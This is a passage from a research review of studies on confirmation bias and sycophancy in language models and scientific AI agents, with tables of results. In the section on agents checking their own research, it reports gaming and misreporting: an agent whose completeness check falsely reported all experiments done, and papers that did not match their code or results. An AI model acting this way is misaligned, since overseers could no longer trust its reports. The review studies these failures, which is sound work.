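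Telling models to consider that they might be wrong barely helped, lowering the average score from 0.075 to 0.072. The prompt may have been too vague, since it described only an attitude, whereas the more successful Think-in-Opposites prompt in the number game gave models a procedure to follow. The opposite instruction, to argue only for the existing belief, raised the average to 0.082. Yet it also produced all three negative scores, on decisions about papers, where one would expect strong entrenchment. He and colleagues do not explain this.

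Another difficulty is that a judge model, usually GPT-4o, estimates the beliefs by reading the reasoning step by step. Suppose a model is 90 per cent sure of "yes" throughout but begins by discussing both sides. The judge might put the probability of "yes" at 60 per cent after the opening and 90 per cent at the end. On a question where the model is equally sure of "no", the judge might go from 40 per cent down to 10. The score would be strongly positive although the model's belief never changed. Other judge models and two human raters gave estimates similar to GPT-4o's, but this doesn't solve the problem, because they also saw only the text.

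Random errors by the judge should push the score down. If the judge overestimates the first belief, the next change will look too small or negative, and the reverse happens if it underestimates. There is also some evidence that the score reflects more than writing style. On forecasts, combinations with scores further from zero tended to be less accurate. He and colleagues did not find this relation for decisions about papers, and it is only a correlation. DeepSeek R1, the only reasoning model of the six, was the least entrenched, but the study did not examine reasoning models systematically.

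### A model's own answer and contrary advice

In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism*, Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) varied whether a model could see its earlier answer. Gemma 3 12B first chose between two possible latitudes for a city. A second prompt either showed this answer or replaced it with "xx", then gave advice supposedly from another language model, with a stated accuracy between 50 and 100 per cent. The researchers invented this adviser so they could make it agree, disagree or give no answer. Gemma then made its final choice.

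| How often Gemma 3 12B changed its answer | First answer hidden | First answer shown |
|---|---|---|
| All types of advice | 32.5% | 13.1% |
| Contrary advice only | 85.0% | 39.2% |
| All types of advice, first answer attributed to another model | 31.3% | 33.2% |

Showing the model its own answer made it much more likely to keep that answer. It also raised the model's confidence in the answer by about 0.21, although the answer contained no new information about the city. GPT-4o and o1-preview also tended to keep an answer when it was visible.

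Showing the first answer made no significant difference when the prompt attributed it to another model (last row of the table). Anchoring would have kept Gemma close to the visible answer whatever its source, so anchoring alone cannot explain the effect. Simple copying can't explain it either. In a test with an easy question about even numbers, Gemma changed the visible answer 74.5 per cent of the time when the researchers had replaced its right answer with a wrong one, compared with 8.8 per cent when its real answer was visible.

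Yet Gemma and GPT-4o gave contrary advice too much weight. The researchers could not test o1-preview for this because they had no access to its token probabilities. Suppose a model is 75 per cent confident in its answer, and an adviser who is right 70 per cent of the time chooses the other one. If the model is right, the adviser disagrees with probability 0.3. If it is wrong, the adviser disagrees with probability 0.7. By Bayes' rule, the model's confidence should become

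$$\frac{0.75 \times 0.3}{0.75 \times 0.3 + 0.25 \times 0.7} \approx 0.56.$$

It should become less sure but keep its answer. But when Gemma's first answer was hidden, its confidence fell 2.58 times as far as Bayes' rule required, averaged over all levels of accuracy. A drop of that size would take the model in this example from 75 to about 27 per cent. Unless its initial confidence was above about 77 per cent, Gemma tended to switch even when the adviser was no more accurate than a coin toss. Gemma gave supporting advice roughly the right weight.

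For this reason, Kumaran and colleagues say that their models did not show confirmation bias, which they define as giving extra weight to evidence that agrees with one's choice. They call the effect of the visible answer a choice-supportive bias. On the broader definition used here, a model that becomes more confident in its answer just from seeing it comes close to confirmation bias, but the response to advice is the opposite of confirmation bias.

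More recent models also hold on to an answer that is already in the conversation. Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, tested models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google on moral questions, such as whether an action was wrong. They inserted a verdict that the model usually rejected, presented it as the model's own earlier answer, and asked again. The models returned to their usual view only about half as often as they would have if they had ignored the inserted verdict, and less often still when it came with a written justification. But a justification did little to protect their answers when a user disagreed, reducing the effect of a fairly confident contrary opinion by only 3.1 percentage points across nine models.

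### Hypotheses suggested by users

These results help explain how confirmation bias relates to sycophancy. If the model's hypothesis and the user's agree, both tendencies support the same answer. If they disagree, confirmation bias favours the model's earlier answer and sycophancy favours the user's, so a model can keep its answer in one conversation and switch to the user's in the next.

In *The Patient Is Always Right?*, Manoranjan, Mock and colleagues (2026) tested whether models change their diagnosis when a patient insists on a wrong one. Nine models read a description of symptoms and listed their five most likely diagnoses. A simulated patient then repeated the same wrong diagnosis over three turns without adding any symptoms. On average, the models adopted the patient's diagnosis as their leading one in 23.2 per cent of conversations, and in 32.1 per cent when it was close to the correct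 diagnosis. In these close cases, the rate was 10.7 per cent for Claude Sonnet 5 and 15.7 per cent for GPT-5.6 Luna.

A small shift towards a plausible suggestion might be reasonable, since patients sometimes know something they haven't mentioned. That reason does not apply to diseases the researchers invented, but Gemma-3-27B still adopted these in half of its conversations, compared with 2.8 per cent for GPT-5.6 Luna and none for Claude Sonnet 5.

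In another 19.5 per cent of conversations, the models switched to a diagnosis that neither they nor the patient had put first. GPT-5.6 Luna changed its leading diagnosis in 41.5 per cent of conversations about close alternatives, far more often than it adopted the patient's. A patient who only expressed doubt prompted a change in the leading diagnosis more often than most patients who named a disease. Much of the apparent bias towards the user's hypothesis may therefore be a general tendency to abandon an answer when criticised, as in Kumaran and colleagues' experiment.

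Huang and Zhang found that sensitivity to a user's opinion and sensitivity to a mild challenge are largely separate weaknesses. GPT-5-mini changed its verdict 38.1 percentage points more often when a user gave a contrary opinion, but only 4.7 points more often when the user challenged it mildly without stating an opinion. For Claude Haiku 4.5, the challenge had the larger effect (21.7 points, compared with 13.1 for the opinion). Across models, sensitivity to opinions barely predicted sensitivity to challenges.

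Users can also influence the reasoning itself. *Talked Out of the Truth* (2026) reports that five multimodal reasoning models often adopted a user's false claim in their chain of thought as well as in their answer. On one reasoning-heavy task, the researchers replaced the affected reasoning with what the model had written without user pressure. This corrected most of the wrong answers, which is good evidence that the distorted reasoning had caused them.

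In *FIGS* (2026), telling models to prioritise accuracy reduced sycophancy in all eight models tested, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1. It also made most of them more likely to treat users coldly or paternalistically.

A model can even strengthen a user's hypothesis without stating anything false, by choosing which evidence to show. Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, had 557 people play a version of the 2-4-6 game in which the rule was "all even numbers". GPT-5.1 supplied the later triples, and after each one the participants stated their hypothesis and how confident they were in it. Every participant got one of five versions of the assistant:

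| How the assistant chose triples | Found the rule | Change in confidence (0–100 scale) |
|---|---|---|
| From a random list of even numbers | 29.5% | -56.8 |
| To contradict the participant's hypothesis | 14.1% | -20.6 |
| To fit the participant's hypothesis | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| No special instructions | 5.9% | +5.4 |

In the fifth version, the researchers told the assistant to be enthusiastic and agreeable but not how to choose triples, and 11.8 per cent of participants found the rule. Flattery thus did no more harm than GPT-5.1's default behaviour. The choice of examples seems to have mattered more. The model may have proposed positive tests of the participant's hypothesis, as other models do with their own hypotheses when they play alone, without trying to please the participant.

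Batista and Griffiths show that such examples can mislead even a perfectly rational person. If someone suspects the rule is "even numbers rising by two" and the assistant picks 8-10-12 because it fits, the triple is no evidence for that rule. But a person who treats it as a random draw from all even numbers will count it as strong evidence, because such a draw would rarely rise by two. The random list may have worked best because its triples broke several patterns at once, whereas 2-8-14, chosen to contradict "rising by two", still fits "evenly spaced even numbers". The confidence comparison is less certain because 16.1 per cent of people dropped out of the random version before giving a final confidence rating, compared with 1.8 per cent for triples chosen to fit the hypothesis.

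## How models respond to evidence against a hypothesis

A model can keep a hypothesis even when given evidence that plainly undermines it. Sadhu, Shahad and Marino (2026) tested this in *DERELAB* with general rules that allow exceptions. For example, a model might read that heavy blocks are normally on the table and that Block A is heavy. If asked whether this supports the conclusion that Block A is on the table, it should answer "yes". If it then reads that Block A is an exception to the rule, it should withdraw that answer.

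The test problems use invented names such as "Kitylu", so models can't answer from memory. Some link many rules in a chain, while others arrange categories in a hierarchy where each category inherits properties from the one above. After each new fact, the model answers "yes", "no" or "unknown", and a program computes the correct answer.

The bias measure is the model's accuracy after facts that support the conclusion minus its accuracy after facts that undermine it, counting only facts that arrive when the model's last answer was "yes". On the rule chains, GPT-5.1 scored 97.0 per cent after supporting facts and 3.5 per cent after undermining ones, a gap of 93.5 points.

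| Accuracy on rule chains | After supporting facts | After undermining facts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 97.0% | 3.5% |
| GPT-5-mini | 87.1% | 20.3% |
| Qwen3-32B, thinking off | 97.6% | 30.7% |
| Qwen3-32B, thinking on | 88.1% | 87.3% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 99.4% | 90.7% |
| Gemma-4-26B | 95.4% | 96.1% |

The researchers tested nine models on both types of problem, running one of them with thinking mode on and off. Accuracy was significantly higher after supporting facts in 17 of the 19 comparisons that they could test statistically. One of those 17 differences, for Qwen3-32B with thinking on, was less than one point and has no practical importance.

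Thinking mode nearly removed the bias in Qwen3-32B. Its gap fell from 67 points to 0.8 on the rule chains and from 30 to 6.5 on the category problems. The prompts required a one-word answer without explanation, so with thinking off the model had no room to work through the rules. But reasoning does not always help this much. GPT-5-mini, a reasoning model, had a gap of 67 points on the rule chains, although it made almost no mistakes on the category problems.

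Gemma-4-26B seemed to be an exception, with no gap on the rule chains. In these problems, the model answers two questions after each fact: whether the conclusion still holds, and whether the fact strengthened it, weakened it or had no effect. When Sadhu and colleagues reversed the order of the questions, Gemma's gap rose to 26 points. Four of the other five models they retested also showed larger gaps. The bias is therefore not limited to one order of questions, though its size depends on the order.

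A large gap may reflect a tendency to answer "yes" rather than attachment to a hypothesis. The right answer is still "yes" after a supporting fact, so a model that always says "yes" would have the largest possible gap. The bias analysis leaves out cases where a model has answered "no" and a new fact restores the conclusion. Comparing those cases with the ones it includes would help separate the two explanations.

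Some of the errors may also be cautious answers of "unknown", which is arguably a sensible reply to learning only that Block A is an exception. GPT-5-mini correctly labelled 95 per cent of the undermining facts as weakening the conclusion. When the right answer changed between the start and end of a problem, it wrongly kept its first answer in only 2 per cent of cases. It therefore doesn't seem to have stuck to "yes" despite the evidence. GPT-5.1 wrongly kept its first answer in 43 per cent of such cases, which is better evidence of a failure to revise.

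### Scientific agents and unused evidence

In scientific work, an agent also has to recognise which results matter to its hypothesis. *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues, 2026) reports more than 25,000 agent runs on tasks from eight domains. Some tasks followed a known procedure, such as running a molecular simulation. Others required the agent to form and test hypotheses, such as identifying an unknown compound from its spectra. The agents used GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 or GPT-OSS-120B.

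For a sample of the runs, the researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.5 label each step in the agent's trace (the record of its reasoning, actions and results). The labels included hypothesis, test, evidence, judgement and commitment to an answer. Claude then drew arrows between related steps, for instance from a hypothesis to its test, from the test to its result, and from the result to a judgement based on it. A result counted as unused if no arrow led from it to a later step, and a trace counted as having no change of belief if no arrow led from an old hypothesis to a revised one.

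In one run, Claude Sonnet 4.5 hypothesized that its unknown compound was an isopropyl ester. It simulated that molecule's spectrum and got a signal from six hydrogen atoms where the measured spectrum had a signal from only three. It wrote "So this isn't isopropyl ester", but later submitted the isopropyl ester as its answer anyway, on the grounds that simulations can have errors.

Overall, 68 per cent of traces contained unused evidence, 71 per cent contained no change of belief, and 26 per cent contained a belief revised after a refutation. The models differed considerably:

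| Share of traces with... | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-4o | GPT-OSS-120B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unused evidence | 81% | 77% | 35% |
| No change of belief | 57% | 78% | 82% |
| A belief revised after refutation | 41% | 21% | 13% |
| A contradiction left unresolved | 23% | 24% | 8% |

The rates of unused evidence are hard to interpret because a trace counts if the agent leaves even one result unused, and an agent that runs more tests has more chances to do so. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the highest rate of the three models, but it also made the most tool calls and was the most successful.

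The labelling rules also treat everything a tool returns as evidence, even a list of files. This may be why unused evidence was most common in routine tasks (82 per cent of traces) and least common in tasks that required hypotheses (60 per cent). In routine work, an agent may leave results unused because it is careless or has nothing to learn from them, neither of which amounts to protecting a favoured hypothesis.

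An unchanged belief may have been right from the start. Similarly, the 26 per cent is a share of all traces, including those where nothing contradicted the agent's hypothesis. Comparing revisions with contradictions that the agent left unresolved is more informative. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, traces with a revision were almost twice as common as traces with an unresolved contradiction, but for GPT-4o they were slightly less common. These rates are uncertain, because another summary in the same paper gives a rate of revision after refutation of only 4 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 1 per cent for GPT-4o.

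One of the tested models labelled the traces, so three experts checked its work on 25 of them. They agreed with 95.7 per cent of its labels and arrows. However, they seem to have reviewed the model's labels rather than labelling the traces from scratch, which makes agreement easier.

The percentages also lack a human baseline. Ríos-García and colleagues judge the agents against ideals of scientific method, such as Karl Popper's cycle of conjecture and refutation, rather than against chemists working on the same problems. Human scientists also leave results unused, so we can't tell from the percentages whether agents are worse.

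### Changing the data but not the question

Changing the evidence is a more direct way to test whether an agent's conclusion depends on it. Zhang and Li (2026), in *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?*, did this with 18 multiple-choice questions about single-cell data, which record how active each gene is in individual cells. One question asks which of four genes was used to identify endothelial cells, the cells that line blood vessels, in the human hamstring tendon. The answer is PECAM1. The data support it because it is more active in endothelial cells than in other cells, by a larger margin than any of the other three genes.

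The researchers made two altered versions of the data. In one they deleted PECAM1, which removed the evidence for the right answer. In the other they swapped its values with those of PAX7, a marker of muscle stem cells, so the data now pointed to PAX7.

All 16 runs on this question answered PECAM1, both with the original data and after the deletion. Claude Opus 5.5 reported that the gene was missing but chose it as "the only option left". Only the three Claude Haiku 4.5 runs stated that the data did not support an answer. After the swap, five runs changed to PAX7 and eleven kept PECAM1.

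Zhang and Li credit an agent with evidence-grounded accuracy only if it passes three checks. It must answer correctly with the original data, change its answer or report the problem when the evidence is gone, and follow the data when they point to a different option. Three of the 16 runs passed. Across all 18 questions, the three Claude models were right 95 per cent of the time with the original data and 83 per cent of the time with no data, but their evidence-grounded accuracy was 41 per cent.

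| Model | Right with original data | Right without data | Followed reversed data | Evidence-grounded accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 98% | 85% | 59% | 35% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 100% | 89% | 52% | 31% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 87% | 74% | 72% | 56% |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 100% | 81% | 65% | 33% |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 94% | 80% | 63% | 35% |

The researchers replaced gene names with meaningless codes in ten of the questions to find out whether the agents were unable to analyse the altered data or were relying on prior knowledge. Without data, the Claude models' accuracy fell from 87 to 27 per cent, close to chance. With the original data, accuracy hardly changed (94 and 91 per cent), so the agents could do the analysis. The share of runs that followed reversed data rose from 58 to 93 per cent.

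This is good evidence that prior knowledge competes with the data, because the data stayed the same. A second comparison fits less well. The agent followed reversed data about as often in runs where it had answered correctly without data (62 per cent) as in the others (57 per cent). But the two groups of runs involved different questions, so comparing them is a weaker test than hiding the names.

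### When it is reasonable to distrust the data

Relying on prior knowledge is not always a mistake. After the deletion, the agents still had to pick one of four genes, and PECAM1 was the best guess. In addition, the question asks which gene "was used" to identify the cells, and swapping two columns in a file doesn't change what the original scientists did.

Even for a question about the cells themselves, surprising data may be wrong. Suppose that an agent is 99 per cent sure that PECAM1 is the right marker and 1 per cent sure that it is PAX7. If PECAM1 is right, labelling errors would make the data point to PAX7 1 per cent of the time. If PAX7 is right, the data would point to it 90 per cent of the time. By Bayes' rule, the probability that PECAM1 is right after seeing the reversed data is

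$$\frac{0.99 \times 0.01}{0.99 \times 0.01 + 0.01 \times 0.90} \approx 0.52.$$

With these invented numbers, the two answers are almost equally likely. An agent with a stronger prior belief, or one that expects more labelling errors, should keep PECAM1. Biologists have studied some of these markers for decades, so a very strong prior belief can be reasonable.

Zhang and Li accept that a scientist might distrust data that contradict known biology, but reply that most runs that kept the original answer never mentioned a conflict. Reversals that looked biologically ordinary, such as a shift in the proportions of cell types, should also have seemed less suspicious, yet agents followed them only slightly more often (67 per cent, against 61 per cent overall).

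They add that agents applied their distrust selectively. In one run, Claude Sonnet 5 found that the gene RHO was far more active in cones than in rods, two types of light-sensitive cell. It decided that the RHO column "looks mis-annotated" and answered "rods" from general knowledge. It may well have been right, since RHO is a classic rod gene. But an agent that looks for errors only when it dislikes the result will tend to confirm what it already believes, even if each doubt is reasonable.

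An agent can keep a well-founded belief and still report that the new data contradict it, and the agents did this to some extent. Among runs that kept the original answer after a reversal, only 13 per cent stated that the data fully supported their answer, compared with 84 per cent of those that followed the reversal. The final answers alone do not show this difference.

### How agents check their own research

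Agents doing open-ended research have to decide whether their own results are good enough. *Into the Unknown* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested nine agents, including GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5, on 15 unsolved research problems, most of them proposed by scientists with ties to US national laboratories. None of the 135 papers the agents produced met all the conditions the scientists had set, and 114 failed an integrity check, often because the paper did not match the code or the recorded results.

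The researchers read the traces of 64 runs to find out why. In 58, they found lenient checking, where an agent treated a limited check as proof that it had met a broader requirement, or accepted a result despite evidence against it. In 34, the agent recognised that it had missed a requirement but reported the shortfall or settled for a weaker solution instead of trying to meet the requirement.

In one case, Claude Fable 5 planned to test four families of mathematical functions at two settings but scheduled them at only one. It then wrote a program that checked whether its experiments were complete by comparing them with the schedule instead of the original plan. The program reported that all 41 experiments were done, although four planned ones were missing. The check could not reveal this error, just as a positive test cannot reveal that a hypothesis is too narrow.

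The agent GPT-5.6-Sol developed a new method that missed its target for sample efficiency and did worse than the baseline on all three materials used to test whether it generalised. After many attempts to improve the method, the agent acknowledged these failures and made them the focus of its paper. Lee and colleagues count this as giving up too early, but it is not confirmation bias, because the agent accepted and reported the unfavourable evidence.

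Lenient checking doesn't always come from confirmation bias either. An agent may stop checking because it has lost track of the plan or tends to finish too soon. The study did not vary what the agents believed, so it can't separate these causes.

### Remedies for agents

Ríos-García and colleagues tested whether good examples would help agents by showing them part of a successful run before they started the same task. In a routine machine-learning task, one or two successful steps were enough to raise the success rate. When the task was to identify compounds or ions, success barely improved until the agent received nearly the whole run, with most of the work already done. The improvement in final answers therefore doesn't show that agents became better at using evidence.

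In replays of failed runs, agents identifying compounds or ions were given all but the last step or two of the failed attempt, and they succeeded at most 12 per cent of the time. They rarely recovered from the earlier mistakes, which resembles models' attachment to their own first answers. Agents in the machine-learning task succeeded at least 40 per cent of the time.

Changing the software framework around the language model made little difference to task success. The researchers compared ReAct, in which the agent writes its reasoning and actions as one text, with a framework that passes tool calls in a structured format. In a statistical model of task success, the choice of framework accounted for 1.5 per cent of the explained variation, compared with 41.4 per cent for the language model's reasoning ability.

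These figures measure only success, and the graphs of hypotheses and evidence covered only ReAct, so the study cannot show whether the other framework changes how agents revise beliefs. Both frameworks were simple, and the study did not test more elaborate designs, such as having a second agent criticise the first. In Zhang and Li's experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 followed reversed data in 67 per cent of runs in Biomni, a framework built for biomedical research, compared with 52 per cent in Claude Code, a general coding tool. Biomni ran each question only once, so the difference may be due to chance.

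A simpler change is to let agents decline to answer. When Zhang and Li added the option "The provided data are insufficient to determine the answer", the Claude models chose it in 57 per cent of runs where the evidence had been deleted and never with the original data. In the runs with deleted evidence, they had earned 77 per cent of the benchmark's credit for the original answer, and this fell to 31 per cent with the new option. The option improved their conclusions less when the data pointed to a different answer, where credit for the original answer fell only from 30 to 21 per cent.

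Lee and colleagues restarted each agent up to five times so that it could review and improve its paper, but this was not enough for any paper to meet every condition. They had no comparison group without restarts, so we can't tell how much the reviews helped.

Another approach is to require agents to record each hypothesis, test and change of belief as they work. Such a record could expose a hypothesis an agent never tested or a refutation it ignored, but it does not by itself make the agent change its conclusion. It is also useful only if the agent keeps it properly. Lee and colleagues required files such as experiment logs and, for some problems, a plan written before the evaluation began. The required files or records were inadequate in 128 of the 135 submissions.
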